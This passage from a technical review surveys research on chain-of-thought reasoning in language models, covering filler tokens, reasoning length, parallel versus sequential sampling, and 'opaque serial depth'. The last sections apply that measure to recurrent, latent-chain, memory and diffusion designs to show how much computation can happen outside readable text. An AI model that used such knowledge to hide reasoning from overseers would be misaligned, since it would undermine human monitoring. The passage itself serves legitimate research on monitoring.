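Shuffling the tokens breaks up the sentence. The number 204 may remain, but it is no longer next to the words that mark it as the total. Accuracy fell to 0.000 on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, the same as with an empty chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

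He and colleagues suggest that the model fails because putting tokens back in order is serial work. But under their own theory, a drop of this kind isn't enough to show this. They construct two transformers that write identical chains for A5, each ending in many copies of the answer. One picks the most common token in the chain, so it still scores 1.000 after the tokens are shuffled. The other first checks that the chain is in the right order, so its score falls to chance. Both transformers' shuffled chains contain the same information, so the drop comes from how the second one reads its chain.

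### Whether a forced answer is a fair test

He and colleagues predicted that erasing the chain would lower accuracy only slightly on tasks that one pass can solve, but they report that this prediction failed. On lists of 4 elements from Z60, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 60% with its chain to 1% with filler. When the task was to count marked items in a text, its accuracy on the longest texts fell from 97% to 17%. These results don't contradict the theorems, which set only an upper limit on how well a model can do without its chain.

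The failures do show that a forced answer is a poor measure of what a model could do without a chain. A reasoning model has learned to work things out in its chain before answering. In the test, thousands of dots replace the chain and the model has to answer at once, a situation that probably never came up in training. Lack of depth can't explain the failure on lists of 4 rotations, even for A5, because multiplying 4 elements takes only two rounds of pairwise multiplication and these models have dozens of layers.

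The choice of replacement also affects the score. He and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 test on 22 Qwen3 checkpoints from reinforcement learning, some trained with correct rewards and some with random ones. They excluded three whose forced answers did not depend on the chain. On all 19 others, filler scored lower than an empty chain, by up to 0.086. Repeating the question until it filled the same space scored higher than filler on all 19, and higher than an empty chain on 12.

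The test is better suited to the narrower question of whether a model's answer depended on what it had written. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when filler replaces the chain, the model was using the chain for most of those problems. To find out whether the model could solve the problems without a chain, researchers would have to show it examples of immediate answers, or train it to give them, and take the best score. That score would still be only a lower bound on what the model can do in a single pass.

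### From useless dots to useful ones

Experiments with filler tokens came before the ceiling theorems, and the early ones found no benefit. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Jason Wei and colleagues, in which models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered directly. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Tamera Lanham and colleagues found the same in 2023 when they replaced chains of thought with dots. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post about work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

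In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman confirmed that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on common benchmarks. But they trained small transformers that learned to use them. According to Brauer and colleagues, the small models learned this only when the training data included chains of thought for the same task with steps that could run in parallel.

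Newer models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues credit this discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, who reported it in recent Claude and Gemini models in 2025 and 2026. On questions that require linking three facts, for example, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem can help.

Brauer and colleagues studied the internal workings of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The prompts included five worked examples with filler before the answer, which showed the models the format.

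| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a capital city or similar name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

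Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet all helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less. Gains grew as the filler got longer, then leveled off and shrank. This may partly explain why He and colleagues saw no benefit from filler as long as a full chain of thought.

The equations look like a serial task. For example, the model is given *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21 and has to find 3*da* − 79. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Brauer and colleagues looked for these intermediate values with the "logit lens", which turns a vector from inside the model directly into token probabilities. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the dots. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model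 wrote it down.

DeepSeek V3 therefore seems to do the same single-pass computation with dots as without them, but over more positions. Brauer and colleagues note that this conclusion rests on a visual comparison on one task. To check that the dots affect the answer, they took the vectors stored at the dots in one problem and inserted them while the model was solving a second problem with a different middle value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th among the model's candidate answers. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases, but switched to the first problem's answer in only 6%.

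These gains are compatible with the necessity theorem. Filler can help a model that is still below the ceiling, in line with Merrill and Sabharwal's padding theorem, but it can't lift the model above the ceiling because it doesn't depend on the content of a chain. Three or four steps of arithmetic fit easily into DeepSeek V3's 60 layers.

The extra positions may help for the same reason they do in London and Kanade's parity test. They come after the question and can attend to all of it. The model can then look up one fact at one position and a second fact at another, and combine them in a later layer. In line with this explanation, Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question.

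However, some gains from filler do not come from extra computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. The largest gains were 13 percentage points. Every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's performance on variable counting, but none improved its performance on nested arithmetic.

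Baherwani and colleagues tested multiplication without worked examples and blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the filler positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler than without. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the answer to a more favorable position. Filler can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. Lists of animals or fruits brought Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy close to zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

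A gain from filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden computation unless researchers also examine the model's internals, as Brauer and colleagues did. A large gain on long A5 products would be more surprising, because it would conflict with the theorem or the conjecture it assumes. In He and colleagues' tests, every model given filler scored at chance on A5, but also on the solvable groups.

### What weights can express and what training finds

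He and colleagues' results for A4 × Z5 show the clearest gap between what a single pass could compute and what training achieves. Each element of this group combines an even rearrangement of four objects with a number modulo 5, so the group has 12 × 5 = 60 elements. Because the group is solvable, a single pass could in principle get every product right. But models without a chain got only a quarter of the products right at length 128, even when trained with labels at every position.

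The 60 elements fall into 15 classes of four. The class of a product doesn't depend on the order of the factors, so it can be found by counting how often each element appears. Four-layer models found the right class with an accuracy of at least 0.999 but guessed among its four members, so their accuracy on the product itself was only 0.249 to 0.251.

The rest of the product also needs only constant depth. Every even rearrangement of four objects is a power of one fixed rotation *r* of three of the objects, followed by one of four "double swaps". (These either exchange two pairs of objects or leave everything in place.) If element *i* consists of the double swap *v*ᵢ and the rotation *r* to the power *a*ᵢ, the product of three elements is

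*v*₁ · (*r*^*a*₁ *v*₂ *r*^−*a*₁) · (*r*^(*a*₁+*a*₂) *v*₃ *r*^−(*a*₁+*a*₂)) · *r*^(*a*₁+*a*₂+*a*₃).

A circuit can first compute the running totals of the *a*ᵢ modulo 3, for all positions in parallel. Each total determines how to convert the double swap at the next position, which takes one table lookup. The result is another double swap, and double swaps can be multiplied in any order, so a second round of counting gives their product. These two rounds are enough for a list of any length, but training never produced the second one.

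Training sometimes fails to teach a model even a computation that takes a single round. On S5, a model can double its chance of being right by working out whether the number of odd permutations is even or odd. On lists of 64 elements, 5 of 8 training runs learned to do this, though the runs differed only in their random starting point. He and colleagues' models, trained only on final answers, didn't learn it at lengths 16 to 64, even after 120,000 steps. Models without a chain, also trained only on final answers, stayed at chance on Z60 for lists of just eight numbers.

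Labels for intermediate results therefore make a large difference to what a model learns, apart from any depth a chain adds. A written chain provides such labels during training and divides the problem into steps that are easy to learn. This could explain why chains help with modular addition and other tasks that don't need them in theory.

Training a model to use filler better has also proved difficult. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, and the model came to strongly favor certain kinds of filler. But neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training produced a benefit from filler that lasted in later tests.

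Large reasoning models don't seem to use the parallel methods for solvable groups either. With their full chains, the Qwen3 models solved the A5, Z60 and A4 × Z5 problems about equally often. He et al. conclude that the models work through the list one rotation at a time in all three cases, although for Z60 they could have added up the numbers.

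## What reasoning length tracks in language models

When the length of their reasoning is not fixed, models tend to write more on harder problems, but the correlation is weak. Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and counted equations to estimate how many dependent steps each problem needs. Chains averaged 558 tokens on problems estimated to need one step and 839 on those estimated to need seven or more. The rank correlation between steps and tokens was 0.221 over 2,317 answers, so step count explains only about 5% of the variation in length rank.

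In some models, reasoning length does not track question difficulty. *m2sv* (2026) tests spatial reasoning with maps and street-view images, and measures difficulty by how long people take to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more as the questions got harder, but Qwen3-VL-8B wrote long chains whose length showed no consistent trend with difficulty. After fine-tuning on the task, Qwen3-VL-8B was more accurate, and its chains were much shorter and nearly the same length for easy and hard questions.

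### Longer chains and wrong answers

Long chains end in wrong answers more often than short ones. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 25 answers per question from eight variants of reasoning models. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the answers by length into five equal groups and correlated length with each group's accuracy.

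The correlation averaged −0.594 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was negative in 29. The three positive correlations all came from GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest effort setting. This fits the pattern described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in which accuracy first rises with length and then falls.

A correlation over five averages measures how steadily accuracy falls, not how far it falls. If the groups were evenly spaced in length and accuracy fell in equal steps, the correlation would be −1 whether accuracy fell from 82% to 78% or from 90% to 10%.

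The groups also mix answers to different questions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 10,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. Without a chain, it would get 5% of the hard ones right. Longer chains then go with lower accuracy, even though they add 35 points on the hard questions. Kurtulush's results on MATH show a milder version of this. From one-step problems to those with seven or more steps, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy with a chain fell from 88% to 83%, but the gain from using a chain rose from 43 to 67 points.

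Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, but errors may still cause length, because a model that has made a mistake may keep writing when it can't find an answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 chains that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for AIME problems. Accuracy fell sharply with length, but among chains of similar length, the wrong ones still contained more unproductive self-reflection.

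Researchers can also study one chain at a time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a finished chain after each step, samples new answers from each cut point, and looks for the shortest prefix that reaches the chain's best accuracy. This measures how much of the chain was unnecessary for the answer, but the necessary part may still consist of steps that could have run in parallel.

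Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the *deep-thinking ratio*, which is the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers. For each token, they apply the logit lens at every layer and find the layer where the predicted probabilities come close to the final ones. In a 36-layer model, a token counts as "deep-thinking" if this happens only at layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" usually settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late. The ratio had an average correlation of 0.687 with accuracy, though the correlation was −0.657 for one model on AIME 2024. The ratio measures depth within each token's own forward pass, not how many tokens build on one another.

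*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that statistics on how a model's internal vectors change during a chain of thought depend on the chain's length as well as the problem's difficulty, so researchers need to correct for length to isolate the effect of difficulty.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (*Performative Thinking?*, 2025) trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters to solve mazes, so that they could compare reasoning length with a known amount of computation. The training data contained 500,000 mazes from one generating algorithm, along with the steps that A*, a standard search method, takes to solve them. They measured difficulty by the number of A* steps.

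The model found a correct path in 80% of new mazes from the same algorithm, and the length of its chains roughly followed the length of the A* search. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a sufficiently different algorithm. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on the problem's complexity. Their results support only the narrower claim that length stops tracking complexity when problems are unfamiliar, because they present scatter plots and don't measure distance from the training data. The model also failed on most of the empty grids, so most of the chain lengths for those grids come from failed searches. A large model with varied training data may find fewer problems unfamiliar,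 but its users usually can't tell which problems those are.

### Benchmarks sorted by presumed depth

Kurtulush's August 2026 comparison sorts five common benchmarks by the depth of computation he assumes they need. Direct answers to most questions were limited to 32 tokens, and chains of thought to 2,048. The last column of his table shows how often a separate language model agreed with his labels on each benchmark.

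| Benchmark | Presumed class | Gain from a chain, in points | Classifier agrees with the assigned type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | P-complete | 54 to 68 | 96% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | P-complete | 55 to 68 | 87% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | L | −29 to 23 | 4% |
| MMLU (mostly knowledge) | TC0 | 2 to 5 | 59% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5% |

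The complexity classes in this table are not justified. Kurtulush calls GSM8K P-complete because its questions chain several calculations, and puts HumanEval in L because programs require following references from one variable to the next. In both cases, each result determines what to look up next, and a parallel machine can shorten such a sequence by doubling. He treats ARC as a type of parity problem, but the classifier labeled most of its questions as fact recall.

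He also reports a correlation of 0.661 between presumed depth and the gain from a chain of thought. The calculation uses only two depths, 4 for mathematics and programming and 1 for MMLU and ARC, so any other difference between the two groups could produce a similar correlation. On ARC, for example, the models already scored 82% to 95% without a chain, which left little room for improvement.

It is easier to defend a simple distinction between questions that need several calculations and questions that mostly need recall. Kurtulush cites Sprague and colleagues, who found that 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU comes from questions where the question or the model's response contains an equals sign.

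Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative than comparisons between benchmarks because the questions are more alike. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy without chain of thought fell from 54% on one-step questions to 7% on questions with seven or more steps. With chain of thought, it fell only from 98% to 93%, though the seven-or-more-step group had just 14 questions. Memorized answers probably don't explain the benefit of chain of thought, since it still added 60 to 65 percentage points on questions with changed names and numbers.

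A chain of thought adds total computation as well as serial depth. Kurtulush acknowledges that his design can't separate the two effects and that the results would look the same if only the amount of computation mattered.

### When writing a proof does worse than answering directly

Written reasoning can also lower accuracy on problems with many steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models learned to write a formal proof before answering, and others learned to give only the answer. The researchers trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

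The statements came from four families, which the researchers compare by *breadth*, the number of different statements of a given size, and *depth*, the number of states a proof passes through, including dead ends. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad families. Models that answered directly did better on the two narrow ones, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest family. Two of the researchers suggest in a Kempner Institute blog post about the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), that long chains dilute the information a model needs.

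This need not contradict the idea that chains help by adding serial depth, because a question with a long proof can still take little depth to answer. In one of the narrow families, the model only has to decide whether a given statement appears in a list, which takes very little depth. In the deepest family, the model must decide whether every pigeon can have its own hole when each may use only certain holes. The formal proofs can grow exponentially, but known matching algorithms find the answer quickly without producing them.

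A model that answers directly can learn such a method, or a shortcut that works for that family of problems, while a model that writes proofs must write out the whole proof. Many of the proof-writing models never reached an answer on the deep problems, though they made fewer ordinary mistakes. They had learned to imitate proofs from a fixed search procedure, so the results may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

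### Permutation puzzles of up to 60 swaps

A model can also write out every step and still fail because its mistakes accumulate. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles with a row of 8, 12 or 16 elements. The model had to list swaps of neighboring elements that would turn the starting order into a target order. Any list that produced exactly the target order counted as correct. A puzzle's depth, from 1 to 60, was the smallest number of swaps that could solve it.

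With a chain of thought but no tools, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. The depth at which accuracy falls below 50%, called the "deterministic horizon", ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles deeper than 20, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% without tools and 76% to 94% with an exact solver. The solver did the entire search, so the remaining failures came from errors in passing the puzzle to it or reporting its answer.

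Guo and colleagues fit GPT-4o's results with an error rate that starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The probability of completing *d* steps without an error is then about

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²),

which gives 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 35% at 30. A constant error rate of 3% would also bring accuracy down to 50% after about 22 steps, so the existence of a horizon isn't evidence of a hard limit. The evidence for rising error rates comes from longer puzzles, where a constant 3% would still leave 22% correct at 50 steps.

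The researchers attribute the rise to attention spreading out as the text gets longer. In five models, more spread-out attention went with lower accuracy, but the researchers acknowledge that both also change with the depth of the puzzle. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of minimum length improved its accuracy by only 0.9 points, which they take as support for a ceiling set by the architecture, though the test used only one small model. The larger o3 had a horizon of 29, below o3-mini's 31, and the researchers suggest that o3-mini's way of reasoning explains its high score. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have longer horizons.

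The number of swaps also overstates the serial depth of the puzzles, because swaps of separate pairs can happen at the same time. A standard parallel sorting method compares the pairs in places 1–2, 3–4 and so on, then those in places 2–3, 4–5 and so on, and repeats. It sorts 16 elements in at most 16 rounds and uses no unnecessary swaps, so a puzzle that needs 60 swaps needs no more than 16 rounds. The horizon measures how many steps a model can carry out reliably, which may be far fewer than would fit in its chain of thought.

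### One long chain or many short ones

Even a perfect correlation between chain length and problem difficulty would not show that the chain performs computation that has to be serial. A model that tries candidate answers one at a time writes more when the correct one comes later, but all of those trials could have run in parallel.

A better test keeps the total number of tokens fixed and changes how many can build on one another. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the longest path through one chain of 10,000 tokens is about 320,000 layers, while the longest path through each of ten separate 1,000-token chains is about 32,000 layers. The total computation is similar, at about 191 trillion operations for the long chain and 168 trillion for the ten short ones.

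*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where one long chain of thought should do better than many short ones. The model receives a list of links in a network with two separate parts and has to find which of two points is connected to a starting point. A transformer can solve this with a chain of polynomial length. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing on large networks, because voting adds only constant depth.

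The theorem doesn't cover chains of moderate length, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers. In their graphs, the route to the target passes through junctions where the model must choose between a short path, a long path and a dead end. Models that learned to search and back up from dead ends solved every problem. Models trained only on shortest paths couldn't pick the right path at the junctions. At the largest size, none of their single attempts gave a valid path.

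At that size, the chance of guessing right at every junction is 1 in 768, so it would take about 530 independent short chains to have an even chance that at least one is correct. When the researchers varied the length and number of chains from the search model, longer chains always beat more chains for the same total number of tokens.

Three models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a smaller version of the task. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and used many of them to describe their plan. Once the chains were long enough, sampling more chains was a better use of extra tokens than lengthening them. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their results are limited to this task and the best mix of chain length and number of chains may depend on the problem. Whether a long chain is needed also depends on the method and the number of layers, since a deeper transformer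 can find paths in a logarithmic number of rounds.

On other tasks, several studies also favor sequential reasoning at an equal token budget:

- *L1* (2025) found that voting over several chains was almost always worse than writing a longer one.
- Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open-weight models on three benchmarks. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat majority voting in 95.6% of configurations.
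- *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports scores of about 0.49 for repeated refinement and 0.45 for separate attempts on competitive programming, with 160,000 tokens each.
- In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B carried out long sequences of simple steps. Voting over direct answers helped only slightly, even with as many tokens in total as a chain of thought.

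Two other studies found that models did better when they used their tokens for several separate attempts than when they extended or revised one attempt. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), small reasoning models had 16,000 tokens for mathematics problems, and separate chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers extended by prompting the model to keep thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two models to revise their answers up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, separate attempts were more likely to include at least one correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that nobody has shown that extending or revising one attempt produces better answers than separate attempts in off-the-shelf models, and it attributes this to the models returning to the same answers.

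Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the extra tokens do. In the network task, a short chain ends before the search is complete, so extra tokens carry out steps needed for the answer. When researchers make a model continue after it has reached an answer, the extra tokens may not advance the computation, so a poor result is weak evidence about serial depth.

If refinement beats majority voting, that isn't clear evidence of serial depth either, because a model that can see its earlier attempts can compare them and keep the best, which a majority vote can't do. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the selection method matters. Five models each wrote three programs per task and then chose one, which lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with a single attempt, largely because the choosing step often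 failed to return a usable program. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, with the same set of programs.

### The same problems with different numbers of tokens

Yang and colleagues also report the cost of each model's single attempts at 60 mathematics problems. Dividing the average cost by the price per output token gives a rough upper limit on how many tokens the model wrote on average.

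| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per problem, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 43,000 |
| GLM-5 | 65% | 55,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 42,000 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52% | 40,000 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42% | 32,000 |

The most accurate model wrote far less than the others. Differences in how companies split text into tokens are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Guo and colleagues cite a related finding by Wu and colleagues that the best chain length gets shorter as models become more capable. A stronger model may do more in each forward pass, find the right approach sooner or leave out explanations. Only the first changes how much serial computation each token represents, and the token count doesn't show which occurred.

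Training also affects length directly. *L1* uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons, so the length of the model's chains partly reflects the limit it was given. A penalty on length can remove repetition and polite phrases without changing the steps. It can also remove intermediate results, so a single forward pass has to do more of the computation between written results.

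Training can also make chains longer for reasons related to serial depth. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned to write direct paths and trained it further on its own successful chains. On medium-sized networks, four rounds of this training raised the share of valid paths from 21% to 92%. The chains grew longer because the model had switched from writing direct paths, which it couldn't do successfully, to a longer search that it could carry out.

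Backtracking makes length especially hard to interpret. If a model spends 2,000 tokens on an approach that fails and then starts again, the first attempt may contribute only the fact that it failed. In that case, the two attempts could have run in parallel, and the 2,000 tokens add computation but almost no serial depth. If the second attempt reuses a result from the first, some of those tokens do add serial depth. The chains in these two cases can have the same length and end in the same correct answer.

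## Serial depth that never appears as text

The longest path through a chain of *T* tokens is (*T* + 1)*L* layers, where *L* is the number of layers the model runs per token, so calculating it from a token count requires knowing *L*. Suppose one model runs 60 layers per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while another runs the same 60 layers five times per token and writes 200. Their longest paths are 60,060 and 60,300 layers, though the first chain has five times as many tokens. A third model might pass vectors instead of words between steps 1,000 times and write only the answer. Its path could be as long as the others', even though it writes almost no text.

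The serial depth between tokens also has to be small compared with the depth the task requires. If a model can do all the serial work a problem needs between two tokens, the length of its chain of thought need not reflect that work.

### Depth between readable points

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this hidden part called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest stretch of serial computation without a human-readable step.

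To calculate the opaque serial depth, they treat the whole computation, including every pass of the model, as a single circuit and mark the points that count as readable. For an ordinary chain of thought, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain and the answer. Each readable point is a function of earlier readable points, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest such function. In an ordinary transformer, every such function is a single forward pass, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass at the longest context, however many tokens the model writes.

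Nobody can find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth from the network's own circuit. Combining two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, counts as one unit of depth, and so does applying a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. Adding *n* numbers takes a tree of depth log₂ *n*, rounded up. The algorithm starts at a readable output and works backwards. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest depth among the operation's inputs, and it stops wherever it reaches another readable point.

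Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero.

| Layer | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0, since there is one input | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2, for four numbers | 1 | 4 |
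| Output | 1 | 2, for four numbers | None | 3 |

The total depth is 9. The units within a layer run in parallel, so widening the network adds far more computation than depth. With eight units per hidden layer, the number of multiplications rises from 24 to 80, but the depth rises only from 9 to 11.

### Why 26 layers have a depth of 4,490

The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length:

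| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The depth is so much larger than the number of layers because each layer is a long sequence of simpler operations, many of which add up long lists of numbers. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers let each token attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. Each of these layers has a depth of 169: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward network, 68 for four normalizations and 2 for adding the results to the running vector. Each normalization has a depth of 17 because it squares 1,152 numbers in one step, adds up the squares in 11 more, and rescales the vector in another five.

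The other four layers attend to the whole context, and at 32,768 tokens each has a depth of 181. Reading in the token and producing the output add another 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Context length has little effect, since a context 64 times as long adds only 12 to a layer's depth.

These bounds depend heavily on the counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds, and its results are 27% to 29% higher than those they worked out by hand. One reason is that the program may treat the last number in a sum as a separate step. Adding a constant to the sum of six products then takes one extra round, although the constant would fit into the same tree.

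*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of 4,490. It allows gates that compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several operations on the same pair of numbers count as one. It also removes most of the normalization from the longest path, because normalization multiplies a whole vector by one number, and a circuit can compute that number while it does the next matrix multiplication. So a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning, and the depths of different models can be compared only if they are counted under the same rules.

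Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than models that use all of them, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. Their program gives a depth of 4,096 for an example mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. But the example also has 28 layers instead of 48, and they calculated its depth for a context of 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

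### Recurrence, latent chains and memory

In the picture with layers as rows and positions as columns, a path through an ordinary transformer goes up one row at every step. Other designs allow different moves, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows in each. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the vectors and *T* the number of tokens. The last column gives values for 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 10,000 tokens. These values ignore constant factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

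| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 800 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 120,000 |
| Continuous latent chain | *L* · *T* (log *T* + log *D*) | 8 million |
| Unreadable lasting memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | No limit |

In a recurrent network, each position receives a state from the previous position in the same layer. A path of dependent computations can therefore move to the next token without moving up a layer. It still can't return to a lower layer, so its maximum length grows with *L* + *T* rather than *L* × *T*, where *L* is the number of layers and *T* is the number of tokens.

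The formula assumes that the recurrence has no shallower equivalent. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that some popular designs do have one. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, normally updates its state one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent method processes the tokens in parallel, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. As with the running total of eight numbers, a function can be computed serially without requiring that much serial depth.

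A continuous latent chain replaces the written chain with vectors. Researchers at Meta built one in 2024, called COCONUT, which feeds the top layer's vector back into the first layer in place of a token. Each step adds another pass through all the layers, so 1,000 steps give 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

The *full-bandwidth transformer*, which another group proposed in August 2026, writes an ordinary-looking chain of thought and passes vectors alongside it. Its tokens may be readable, but they no longer limit opaque depth, because a path can go through the vectors and bypass the text. A readable chain keeps opaque depth low only if everything that returns to the lower layers has to pass through it.

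The last row of the table covers models that store vectors from one conversation and read them in later ones. If a model can read an entry, process it further and write back the result, the serial computation behind that entry keeps growing for as long as people use the model. Memory stored as readable text adds no opaque depth.

### One model, two depths

The meaning of "readable" matters for DiffusionGemma, a *text diffusion model* that Google DeepMind released in 2026. It writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, revising all the tokens in a block together. Each block starts as random tokens. In each step, the network processes the prompt and the whole draft, and predicts a token for every position. It keeps the most certain predictions, puts new random tokens in the other positions, and repeats this up to 48 times. The model then adds the finished block to the prompt and starts the next one.

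Each step passes the next one the draft's tokens, which anyone can read, and one extra vector per position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" 40%, the draft shows only one token, but the next step also receives 0.6 times the vector for "8" plus 0.4 times the vector for "9".

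In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program to calculate the depth under both assumptions, at a context of 256,000 tokens. They compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture it adapts.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
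| DiffusionGemma, if what passes between steps is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure is for the full 48 steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make the depth about a third as large, or closer to ten times that of Gemma 4. The program also counts some sorting operations used only for efficiency, which may be why it gives Gemma 4 26B A4B a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750.

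Both DiffusionGemma rows in the table describe the same model. They differ only in the decision about the vectors, which changes the result by a factor of 26.

Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure with two experiments. In the first, they limited each vector to information about the few most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. When they kept only the tokens above 3% probability, or only the top eight, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. On average, the model doesn't seem to need the less probable tokens.

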